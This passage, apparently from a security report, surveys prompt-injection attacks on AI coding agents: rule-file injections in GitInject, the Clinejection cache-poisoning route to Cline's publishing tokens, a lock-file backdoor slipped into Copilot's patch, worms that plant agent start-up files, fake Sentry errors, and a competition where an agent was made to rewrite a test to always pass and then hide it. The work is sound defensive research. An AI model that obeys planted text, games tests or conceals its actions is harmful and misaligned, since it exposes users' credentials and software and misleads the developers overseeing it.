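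Attacks tested in real pipelines gave very different results from simulated ones. GitHub's standard step for downloading a project into a pipeline leaves the job's token in a file on disk, and several of the successful attacks read it from there. A simulated shell has no such file, so a test can record an attack as failed even when the model followed the injected instructions. Isbarov and colleagues ran matching attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools, and compared 69 cases. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in real pipelines and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that didn't. Two other simulators missed all 14.

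The real platform sometimes blocked attacks that would have succeeded in a simulation. In one attack, an error message in a test log contained an instruction for Claude to move the label of a published version onto unreviewed code. Claude did it in all five runs when the request came from the repository owner's account. When it came from an outsider, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub happens to leave blank in that case.

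An attacker can plant text in a pull request description or an issue, or can open a pull request that adds a rule file such as CLAUDE.md. In the second case, the pipeline downloads the proposed change so that the agent can review it, and the harness then loads the attacker's file as the project's own instructions.

| Model | Attacks that worked through a description or issue | Attacks that worked through a rule file |
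|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in a description or an issue, but seven followed both attacks in a rule file. In one pair of tests, the request for Gemini's API key failed in all five runs with each Gemini model when it was in the description, but succeeded five times out of five when it was in GEMINI.md.

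The other rule-file attack needed no credentials or commands. A pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens, along with a CLAUDE.md file that said a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but caught it when the file was absent. A real project might well have a rule like that, so this instruction is much harder to recognise as an attack than a request for a password.

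Once the harness has loaded a stranger's rule file, the model has to judge the file by its content alone, even though the harness could have checked where it came from. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the model can't distinguish such a file from the owner's, which is a little too strong, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused.

The results are consistent but come from few trials. The researchers ran each attack five times per setting, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same outcome. Ten rewordings of each of two attacks, tried on Sonnet 4.5, didn't change the outcome by either route. Still, five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and two rule-file attacks per model are too few to estimate how often a model would resist in general. The researchers repeated two of the attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, and the rule files worked there every time.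 On Hugging Face, a plain description was also enough to steal a token, possibly because its agent treats both kinds of text alike.

### Which settings stopped the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and checked whether the agents could still do five ordinary review tasks.

| Setting | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
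|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including rule files, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The three settings above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four settings above together | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
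| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk is easy to recommend because it takes one line of configuration and had no measured downside in these tests. The trusted-author filter stopped every attack in the set, partly because all of them came from untrusted authors, and it works by denying outside contributors an automatic review. An agent that is only allowed to advise can't merge bad code by itself, but a successful injection still makes its advice wrong.

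Removing Markdown files stops only the rule files written in Markdown. Gemini CLI also loads commands from another type of file, and Claude Code's component accepts custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these routes. They expect any fixed list of files to go out of date as vendors add new ones.

### What a more capable model would have changed

A different model would have been equally exposed in nearly all of these attacks, because the pipeline starts the agent and the harness puts the stranger's text into the context before the model makes any decision.

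Compliance would probably have been lower. In GitInject, each company's newest model resisted at least as many attacks as its older ones, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest resisted every attack in the comparison. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both rule files. Isbarov and colleagues caution that their results can't separate capability from differences in training or system prompts. An attack they left out of the comparison also worked on Opus 4.7. It used an extremely long pull request description to run up the owner's bill, by an estimated $1.11 each time. The agent only had to keep working, so it had no suspicious command to refuse.

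These studies give less evidence about how capability affects whether an agent completes an attack, because the attackers had already done the difficult part. Guan worked out how to get past Copilot's three protections, and Copilot only had to run what he had written, so a stronger model would have added little. Capability might matter more when a defence blocks the attacker's exact command, as Anthropic's first fix did, because a stronger model could look by itself for another command that achieves the same goal. A stronger model is also less likely to make a mistake in the series of exact requests needed to leak a secret through download counters.

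The damage from a stolen token depends on what the token permits, regardless of which model leaked it, whereas the damage from a misleading review depends on how much the maintainers rely on the reviewer. If a better model has caught real flaws for months, the maintainers may stop checking its approvals. A rule file that hides one flaw from that model could then do more harm than the same file would with a weaker model.

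## Clinejection: from an issue title to a malicious software release

A stolen token does the most damage when it can publish software, because the project's users then install whatever the thief releases. On 17 February 2026, someone used such a token to publish an altered version of the open-source coding agent Cline. The theft probably began with the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI agent in Cline's build pipeline was set up to read. Security researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness about seven weeks earlier and named it Clinejection.

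### How a triage agent could reach the publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to give a first response to new issues. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the harness copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. It used Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time.

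The agent's permissions looked modest. It could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything, and the only secret directly within its reach was an Anthropic API key. Khan worked out a longer route to the publishing tokens:

1. The title tells the agent to install a helper package before it starts work. The package belongs to the attacker, and installing it runs the attacker's code.
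2. That code replaces files in the pipeline's cache, where jobs keep downloaded libraries to save time. All jobs on the project's main branch share one cache.
3. During the night, another job builds and publishes a test version of Cline. It loads the altered files and so runs the attacker's code as well.
4. The nightly job holds the publishing tokens, and the attacker's code sends them out.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite files already in the cache. But since a change in November 2025, an attacker has been able to get old files deleted and replace them within minutes.

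Even if Cline had kept separate tokens for its test version, an attacker could have used them to publish the real one. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and both versions had the same publisher. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used one package for both versions of its command-line tool.

### What Khan tested and what an attacker did

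Khan tried the first step in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. He inferred the rest of the route from Cline's configuration, although he had used the same cache technique in reports to other projects.

He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January and tried three more times to reach someone, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

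Someone else had already found the weakness. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from GH Archive. An account called glthub-actions, with an "l" where the first "i" should be, had opened the issue on 28 January, then closed it five minutes later and renamed it "user error". The original title closely followed Khan's test issues, which had been in a public repository for weeks.

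Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of his own cache-poisoning tool. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had working Cline tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff deleted the wrong npm token, which left the exposed one active. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. The thief used the exposed token six days after Cline's reassurance.

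| Step | What Khan did | Evidence of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent run outside code | Tested it in a copy of the repository | A matching issue on 28 January |
| The code poisons the shared cache | Worked it out from the configuration | Unusual failures in nightly jobs |
| The nightly job leaks the tokens | Worked it out from the configuration | The anonymous email, and later use of the npm token |
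| An altered release reaches users | Warned that it could happen | Cline confirmed it on 17 February |

The steps between the issue and the release are still inferred, although the dates fit together well. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token. Bargury is highly confident that glthub-actions was responsible for both the issue and the release.

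### What the users received

The altered release, version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and then deprecated 2.3.0.

Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, including those by automated systems. StepSecurity, the company that published this analysis, flagged the release within 14 minutes. It noticed that a user account had published the package by hand and that the usual cryptographic proof of origin was missing.

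Cline and StepSecurity disagree about how dangerous the release was. Cline points out that OpenClaw is legitimate software and calls the payload benign. StepSecurity's Likhith calls it particularly dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands, read the whole disk and keep working in the background, and because older versions had a flaw that let an attacker take control of it. The flaw is weak evidence, since the developers had already fixed it and the script installed the latest version. But installing an agent with such broad access without the user's permission is still serious.

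Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The payload was mild, and the same account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. If he is right, users were spared because of the attacker's intentions. The same token could have delivered a program that steals passwords. The extension was a far bigger target, because it has more than five million installs and can update itself. Cline properly revoked the extension's tokens on 9 February, but if the thief took them from the nightly jobs, they had been usable for about a week by then.

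### Which change would have broken the chain

The simplest fix would have been to remove the triage agent's shell, which it didn't need for sorting issues. Without the shell and the tools for writing files, the issue title could not have made the agent install anything. Cline now describes the old setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

Khan also recommended that jobs with publishing tokens stop using the cache. This would make each build a few minutes longer, but it would have protected the releases even if the agent had followed the injected instructions. It would also protect them if an outsider took over any other job. It would not have protected the API key. A separate publishing identity for the test version would have limited the attacker to releasing a bad test version.

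Changing the model is a less reliable defense. A newer model might well have refused, given how the newest Claude and GPT models performed in GitInject. But the issue title contained a request for an ordinary installation, presented as something the agent needed for its task, and one of the strongest models of its time complied in all of Khan's tests.

Once Claude had complied, its ability hardly mattered because it only had to run one command. The attacker's code ran during the installation, before Claude could inspect it, so a much weaker model could have completed the attack just as well.

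### A backdoor in the agent's own patch

An attacker can also reach a project's users without stealing a token, by getting the agent to include a flaw in its work. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* demonstrated this on GitHub's Copilot coding agent, using a small web application that the security firm had built for the purpose.

Its researchers opened an issue that asked for Spanish and French translations. The issue also contained text that GitHub did not display but Copilot received. They found that GitHub removed HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, so they used a different kind of markup. (Guan's attack on Copilot did use an HTML comment, so the filter may not have covered every case.)

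The hidden text imitated an earlier conversation in which the user had asked for an extra setup step and the agent had agreed to do it discreetly. The trick relied on the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured. Copilot added the translations, carried out the extra step and opened a pull request that looked normal.

The extra step had changed one address in a lock file. This is a long, machine-written list of the exact libraries a program uses and where to download them, and programmers rarely read it line by line. The new address led to an altered copy of a real library, which would let the attacker run commands on any server that hosted the application.

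This route requires a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot and later accept the pull request. The maintainers would then build and publish the malicious release themselves. It would carry a valid proof of origin, so it would pass the check that exposed Cline 2.3.0, and there would be no stolen token to revoke.

Reading the issue more carefully may not help either. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan describes an attack in which Copilot added a vulnerability to a project's build pipeline, which the attacker could exploit directly. When the maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the malicious text was invisible even in the raw version that GitHub supplies to programs.

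Trail of Bits deliberately gave the agent as little work as possible. A prepared script changed the lock file, and Copilot only had to run the script and not mention it. Like the Cline attack, this tested the model's compliance far more than its skill. A more capable model could probably write its own subtle flaw from a short description, which would leave no strange address for a reviewer to find. The firm showed that the attack can work but gave no success rate.

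### Nx: malware that puts local agents to work

Cline 2.3.0 only installed one unwanted program. Other malicious packages steal credentials from each machine they reach, and some have used the coding agents installed there.

An early example is the attack on Nx, a tool for building software that had 4.6 million downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of it. These were available for four hours according to Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), and for just over five according to Kurmi (2025) of StepSecurity.

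The attackers got the token through a title too, in this case a pull request's. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) traces the theft to a pipeline job that inserted pull request titles into its code without cleaning them, so an attacker could write a title that ran as a command. This older kind of injection, which programmers know how to prevent, did not involve deceiving a model.

The malware ran as soon as someone installed the package. It used ordinary methods to collect cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and GitHub and npm tokens. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reported the next day that the malware also looked for the command-line agents of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. According to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025), it started these agents with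 their built-in protections switched off. Snyk adds that it prompted them to list sensitive files. The malware then uploaded what it had found to a public GitHub repository.

The malware already had the user's permissions and prompted the agents directly, so unlike Cline's triage agent, they gave the attacker no new access. They may have improved the search, since a model can recognise a password in an unexpected place, whereas a script looks for file names on a list. A stronger model would search more thoroughly if it complied, though it might also be more likely to refuse. It is unclear how much the agents added to the losses, because the malware was also stealing credentials without them.

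### Miasma: a worm that leaves files for the next agent

Miasma is a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) dates the attack on the company's projects to 29 May 2026. The attackers used a GitHub account they had taken over through a malicious editor extension. They put the worm into 32 packages and also changed configuration files so that the worm would infect developers who opened the project's folder.

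Most of the worm's behaviour required no agent. Microsoft (2026) found that the malware in the Red Hat packages ran automatically on installation and collected credentials for GitHub, npm and the large cloud services. In build pipelines, it read secrets from the memory of running jobs. It then used stolen npm access to publish infected versions of the victim's other packages, which spread the malware to people who installed them. The Red Hat packages carried genuine proof of origin because the attackers had released them through the company's real pipeline.

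The worm could also spread through the files it left for coding agents. On 3 June, the attackers pushed it directly into source repositories, including five that belonged to one maintainer, all within 49 seconds. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found the same malicious program in each, and several small files whose only purpose was to start it.

| Planted file | What starts the malware | Does a model have to follow an instruction? |
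|---|---|---|
| Settings for Claude Code and Gemini CLI | The harness runs a command when a session begins | No |
| Rule file for Cursor, an AI code editor | The model reads an instruction to run the program | Yes |
| Task file for the editor VS Code | The editor runs a command when the folder opens | No |
| The project's test command | A person, a pipeline or an agent runs the tests | No |

Only the Cursor file is a prompt injection. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the harness runs the command automatically, so the model's ability to recognise attacks makes no difference. The test command poses a different problem, because an agent fixing a bug will run the tests as a normal part of its job.

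SafeDep writes that the malware runs without further interaction once a developer opens the folder or starts Claude Code in it. That may overstate the risk for tools such as Gemini CLI, which in interactive use waits for the user to trust the folder. But people who have just downloaded a project to work on it have little reason to refuse.

Other worms have planted files for agents. Hive Security (2026) reports that a related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, had already used Claude Code's start-up commands on 19 May, in a wave that infected 323 packages. A worm described in *SANDWORM_MODE* added an MCP server to its victims' tools and embedded instructions for coding assistants in it.

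SafeDep found 123 repositories with the Miasma worm's start-up files for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and considers this a minimum because GitHub's search doesn't cover everything. On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after the worm had reached them, according to Dataminr (2026). These figures count infected projects, but the number of developers whose machines were infected through an agent is unknown.

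Four days later, someone published what they claimed was Miasma's source code. Dataminr counted 15 AI coding tools among its targets, including Codex, Copilot and Cline. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* explains that, for tools that use instruction files, the worm adds a sentence telling the model to run a command and not mention it to the user. The longer list may partly reflect what the worm's developers hoped to target, since Dataminr could confirm planted files for only three of the 15 tools in the 5 June wave, and the code's documentation marks several other features as broken or untested.

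### Why the worm can keep going

Such a worm grows or dies out depending on how many other projects each infected project infects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers open an infected project before anyone cleans it up. Six use tools that run the planted command automatically, two use an agent that reads a planted instruction and follows it half the time, and the other two use neither. The malware runs on seven of their machines on average. If one machine in five holds a token that lets the worm into one more project of the same kind, each infected project infects 1.4 others on average, so the worm grows.

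If a better model refused the instruction every time, the figure would fall only to 1.2, and the worm would still grow. If instead the models stayed the same but the harnesses and editors stopped running commands from unfamiliar folders, it would fall to 0.2 and the worm would soon die out. The real proportions could differ a lot, and the spread of a worm that relied entirely on rule files would depend much more on the model.

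Cleaning up is also harder than it was for Cline. Removing the infected package doesn't remove the planted files, so the next session can restart the malware, which can then steal the replacement credentials. Miasma monitors the GitHub tokens it has stolen and may try to erase the user's files if someone revokes the tokens. Developers therefore have to remove the planted files before they change their credentials.

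The attackers can also operate without the agents. On 14 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) found a version of Miasma in four packages of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Its components for infecting AI tools and spreading to other packages were switched off. The malware started when another program loaded the package, so the common defence of blocking install scripts did not stop it.

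Some Miasma packages contained a prompt injection aimed at defenders. Dataminr describes a long comment at the top of the malicious code with fake instructions about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment was probably meant to make a language model refuse to analyse the file, so that an automated scanner would not reach the malware. Scanners that don't use a language model are unaffected. A model with stricter safety training could be easier to stop this way.

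## The clean repository: malicious code run while fixing an error

Miasma's start-up files contain a command that a scanner can look for. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, showed that an attacker can leave much less for a scanner to find. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. A few steps later, an attacker had a command line on the developer's machine.

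The project looked like an ordinary deployment tool. Its setup notes listed two steps, installing some libraries and then running an initialisation command. Until someone ran that command, the program failed with an error that named it. The command started a script that looked up a "configuration value" in DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses and also lets a domain's owner publish short pieces of text. The attacker owned the domain and had published a malicious command there, which the script ran. The developer saw only a message that the environment was ready.

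| What Claude Code did | Why it looked reasonable | What it left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Read the setup notes and installed the libraries | The developer wanted a working project | Who had written the project |
| Tried to use the program | This is how people check an installation | Nothing that mattered yet |
| Accepted the error message's explanation | Many programs need initialising, and the message was accurate | That the attacker had also written the message |
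| Ran the initialisation command | The notes and the error both named it | What the script behind the command would do |

Claude Code did not decide whether to run the malicious command, because the script fetched and ran it during a step already under way.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code and that the agent had no chance to see the payload. They are right about the payload, but the script visibly fetched text from an unfamiliar domain and ran it, and a careful programmer who opened the file would have stopped there. This is harder for an automated scanner to flag, since legitimate installers also download and run things. The attacker can also keep the DNS text harmless while people review the project and change it later, without touching the repository.

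A person following the notes by hand would have run the same command, so the trap doesn't require an agent. But an agent runs the command without stopping to wonder what it does, as a person might. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that an attacker could spread the link through a job advert or a tutorial.

They give no number of attempts, success rate or model version, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. They also don't mention a response from Anthropic, and two press reports, SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* and TechRadar's *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this*, include no statement from the company.

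### How this differs from a planted command

In older attacks on coding agents, the planted text gave the agent a command. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, put malicious instructions into rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In the worst case, the agent ran the attacker's commands in 84% of attempts. In GitInject, malicious rule files still worked on most models, but the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI refused to follow them.

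Those models may have refused because the requests were out of place. A developer who wants a code review has no use for a copy of the API key. Nothing in the 0DIN repository's notes or error message looks out of place, because all of it serves the developer's goal. The program did need initialising, and the error message correctly named the command that would do it.

The error message is still an indirect prompt injection, since a stranger wrote it to make the agent act. But an agent can't ignore error messages, just as it can't ignore issues, so it has to open the script to judge what the command will do.

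The attack therefore relies on ordinary competence to make the agent comply. A weak agent might misread the notes, fail to install the libraries and never reach the error. A better one gets the project working as far as the error, finds the documented fix and applies it. The attack then needs no further skill from the agent, as with the package that Cline's triage agent was set up to install.

### Agentjacking: fake errors in a monitoring service

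An attacker can also send an error to a project that the developer wrote and trusts. Sentry collects error reports from running applications, and developers can connect their agents to it through MCP. Websites send these reports with a key that is visible in the page's code. Sentry treats the key as safe to publish because it only allows sending, but anyone who copies it can also send reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the company's researchers sent fake errors this way. Each error contained a "Resolution" section, styled like Sentry's own advice, that recommended running a package the researchers controlled. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open Sentry errors, the agent fetched the fake error through Sentry's MCP server and ran the package with the developer's permissions. Tenet calls this agentjacking.

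Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the attack worked 85% of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. This appears to be a rate per attempt, but Muncaster does not give the number of attempts or separate results for each agent. Tenet also counted more than 100 agents that acted on its planted errors, and 2,388 organisations with usable keys. The count of organisations measures potential exposure, since an organisation is at risk only if an agent that can run commands reads its error reports.

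The 85% success rate is much higher than in GitInject, where most models refused every attack in a description or an issue. The tests differ in too many ways to explain the gap with confidence, but one likely reason is that the developer had asked for a fix and the planted text looked like one. The agents also ran the package when their prompts included a warning to ignore untrusted data.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. The filter does little against an attacker who can reword the text. But the underlying cause is hard to fix, because a website's genuine errors come from strangers' browsers, and an attacker can send fake ones the same way.

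*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reports that Tenet extended the attack to other monitoring tools in August. Cloudflare's firewall copies each suspicious web request it blocks into a log, so an attacker can plant text there by sending a request that the firewall is certain to block. An agent that reviews the log may then follow instructions in that text and redirect the company's web traffic and email to the attacker.

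This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code on Cloudflare's recommended setup. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

In another version, Sentry's own AI assistant, Seer, read a fake report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. The coding agent then received the fix from Seer, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Tenet specialises in securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the weakness it describes follows from how these tools pass on text.

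### Beyond the Payload: what the developer's request changes

The demonstrations by 0DIN and Tenet each use a request that leads the agent straight to the trap. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the request in *Beyond the Payload*. They took 20 real open-source projects and added code that would send a system file to a simulated attacker's server. The code was in a file that runs when someone builds or tests the project. It contained no text addressed to the model, and the agent only had to do its normal work for the attack to succeed.

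They gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four tasks in four wordings, with three sets of standing instructions. In half the runs, the malicious code was in the file itself, and in the other half the file called a script deeper in the project. Across 20 projects, this made 1,920 combinations, and they ran each one once. They counted an attack as successful if the server received the file. They used a language model to judge from each transcript whether Codex had explicitly warned about the code, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample of 192.

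| What varied | Setting | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Runs in which Codex raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Run the tests and make them pass | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| | Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| | Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| | Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Wording | Plain request | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| | Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% |
| | Very short and indirect | 20.5% | 10.6% |
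| | Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% |
| Standing instructions | None | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| | Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| | Ordinary skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The task mattered most by far. The attack succeeded more than five times as often when Codex ran the tests as when it fixed a bug (Zhu and colleagues give the ratio as 4.5, but that doesn't match the rates they report). The malicious code was in a test file for both tasks. The difference probably comes from how much of the project Codex ran. To fix a bug, it could read and edit a few files and run only the tests for those files.

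Installing the project produced fewer successful attacks than running the tests and almost four times as many alerts. Among the runs without standing instructions in which Codex read the malicious file, it raised an alert in 36% of installations but only 11% of test runs, so overlooking the test files doesn't explain the difference. The malicious code was in a configuration file for the installation task and a test file for the others, so the type of file may matter as much as the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Codex treats a configuration file as something to check and a test file as something to run.

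The wording had a much smaller effect. Very short requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with plain ones, after adjusting for task and standing instructions. This could easily be chance, because the p-value was 0.036 and three wordings were compared against the plain one. Typing errors had no detectable effect.

Zhu and colleagues also give opposite explanations for the effect of short requests. They write in one passage that Codex explores the project more thoroughly and so discovers the malicious files, and in another that it does less work and never reaches them. The second explanation fits better, because short requests produced slightly fewer alerts and fewer completed tasks. Codex finished the job without falling for the attack in 40.5% of runs with short requests and 42.5% with plain ones, so a developer would gain nothing by being brief.

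Skills are reusable instructions that teach an agent how to do a type of work. Adding security rules to them, such as a ban on running unverified code, raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the alert often came after the code had already run. With the plain wording, the rules seemed to help with installation, where attack success fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, but made little difference in test runs, where it fell from 52.5% to 50%. Each of the last four figures comes from only 40 runs.

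These agents could run any command without approval, and the attacker's goal was always to steal a file. The results might differ for agents that need approval before running commands, or for attacks with a different goal.

### Is a more persistent agent more exposed?

An agent that stops at the first error and asks for help would not have fallen for 0DIN's trap. An agent that keeps trying therefore seems to be in more danger, and one pair of runs in *Beyond the Payload* supports this. Codex's task in both runs was to add a missing feature to QMK, software for keyboards. After a plain request, Codex made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands, one of which reached the malicious code. After a very short request, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and stopped before reaching the code because it did less work, not because it was more careful.

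The comparison between agents points the same way, but weakly. These are the results without skills or security rules:

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Raised an alert | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0% |

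Zhu and colleagues call Claude Code the most resistant agent, but it completed none of its 610 tasks. Either it was barely working in this setup or the researchers' measure of completion was faulty. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a third of Codex's attack rate with the same model, but it also raised fewer alerts and finished fewer tasks, so its lower attack rate may come from doing less. The completion figures may be unreliable, since another table in the paper gives a different figure, 64.3%, for Codex with GPT-5.4 under the same conditions.

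The attack rate was almost the same for GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was more capable, that neither protected the developer nor increased the danger in this test.

Persistence can also protect the developer if the agent puts some of its extra effort into inspection. In one installation of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, Codex read the configuration file before running anything, noticed a suspicious command that would run during installation, and warned the user. In the matching test run, it read a malicious test file but treated it as part of the test setup, and went on fixing and rerunning the tests without warning the user.

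Both kinds of behaviour also appeared on the same task in mybatis-plus, a Java database library. After a plain request, Codex found the malicious block in the build file and removed it. After a request with typing errors, it read the same file but concluded that the problem was a missing Java installation. It installed Java and continued the build, which ran the malicious code. This closely resembles the 0DIN case, because the agent enabled the attack by solving a practical problem. But these are single pairs of runs that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they can't show how often a change of wording has this effect.

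Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that gives up easily reaches the trap in 50% of its runs and never inspects anything, while a persistent agent reaches it in 90%. The persistent agent is safer only if it recognises the danger in time in more than 44% of the runs that reach the trap. Codex's alert rates of 36% and 11% after reading a malicious file would be too low, even if every alert had come in time.

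None of these studies varied persistence alone, for instance by limiting the number of steps while keeping the model and request the same. Persistence plausibly increases exposure for agents that run code without reading it, but this is unproven as a general rule. Whether more reasoning would make an agent inspect code more carefully is a separate question.

Inspection also has to cover everything a command runs. In the 0DIN repository, the initialisation command looked harmless, the script behind it looked suspicious, and the malicious text was outside the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. Unless the harness runs the exact copy it checked, an attacker can still get around this by changing the DNS text between the check and the run.

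Tenet advises blocking outgoing connections by default and having a person approve every command. The block could stop the 0DIN attack whatever the model decides, if it covers DNS lookups or the connection back to the attacker. Approval is weaker protection here, because the developer would see a request to run the command that the project's notes recommend.

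## A public attack competition: are more capable models harder to hijack?

Most of the tests described so far used attacks written in advance. In a public competition, the attackers can read the model's response and try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models this way. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

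The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. The interface hid the models' names, though, so participants couldn't easily target a model because of its reputation.

### What counted as a success

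The competition had 41 scenarios. Fifteen involved coding agents, 18 involved agents with other tools such as email, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Four scenarios served as a pilot, so the main results cover 37.

In each scenario, the participant could see the conversation so far, knew which harmful act to make the agent perform, and could write one piece of the text the agent was about to read. In one coding scenario, a user had asked an agent to contribute to a database driver. A participant wrote in the project's documentation that a certain test was unreliable and should always pass. The agent rewrote the test so that it could never fail, then told the user that this made the test more stable.

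That attack met the competition's two conditions, which were that the agent carry out the harmful act and that its final reply conceal that anything was wrong. In most scenarios, a program checked the act, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and sometimes on other criteria, such as whether it gave the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios tested only the act, and two tested only the reply.

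The participants had advantages over the stranger who wrote issue 212, who can't see Ines's conversation with her agent. Gray Swan also had vendors turn off the filters that some normally run alongside the model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single message to the agent. The bound isn't strict, because many participants were casual visitors (the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity) and a skilled team could do better.

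### From 0.5% to 8.5%

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, it was 2.51% in the coding scenarios, 3.13% in computer use and 4.82% with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lowest because they built those scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. If so, the coding figure is more realistic but is weak evidence of how models would handle unfamiliar situations.

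The best result looks much weaker when counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

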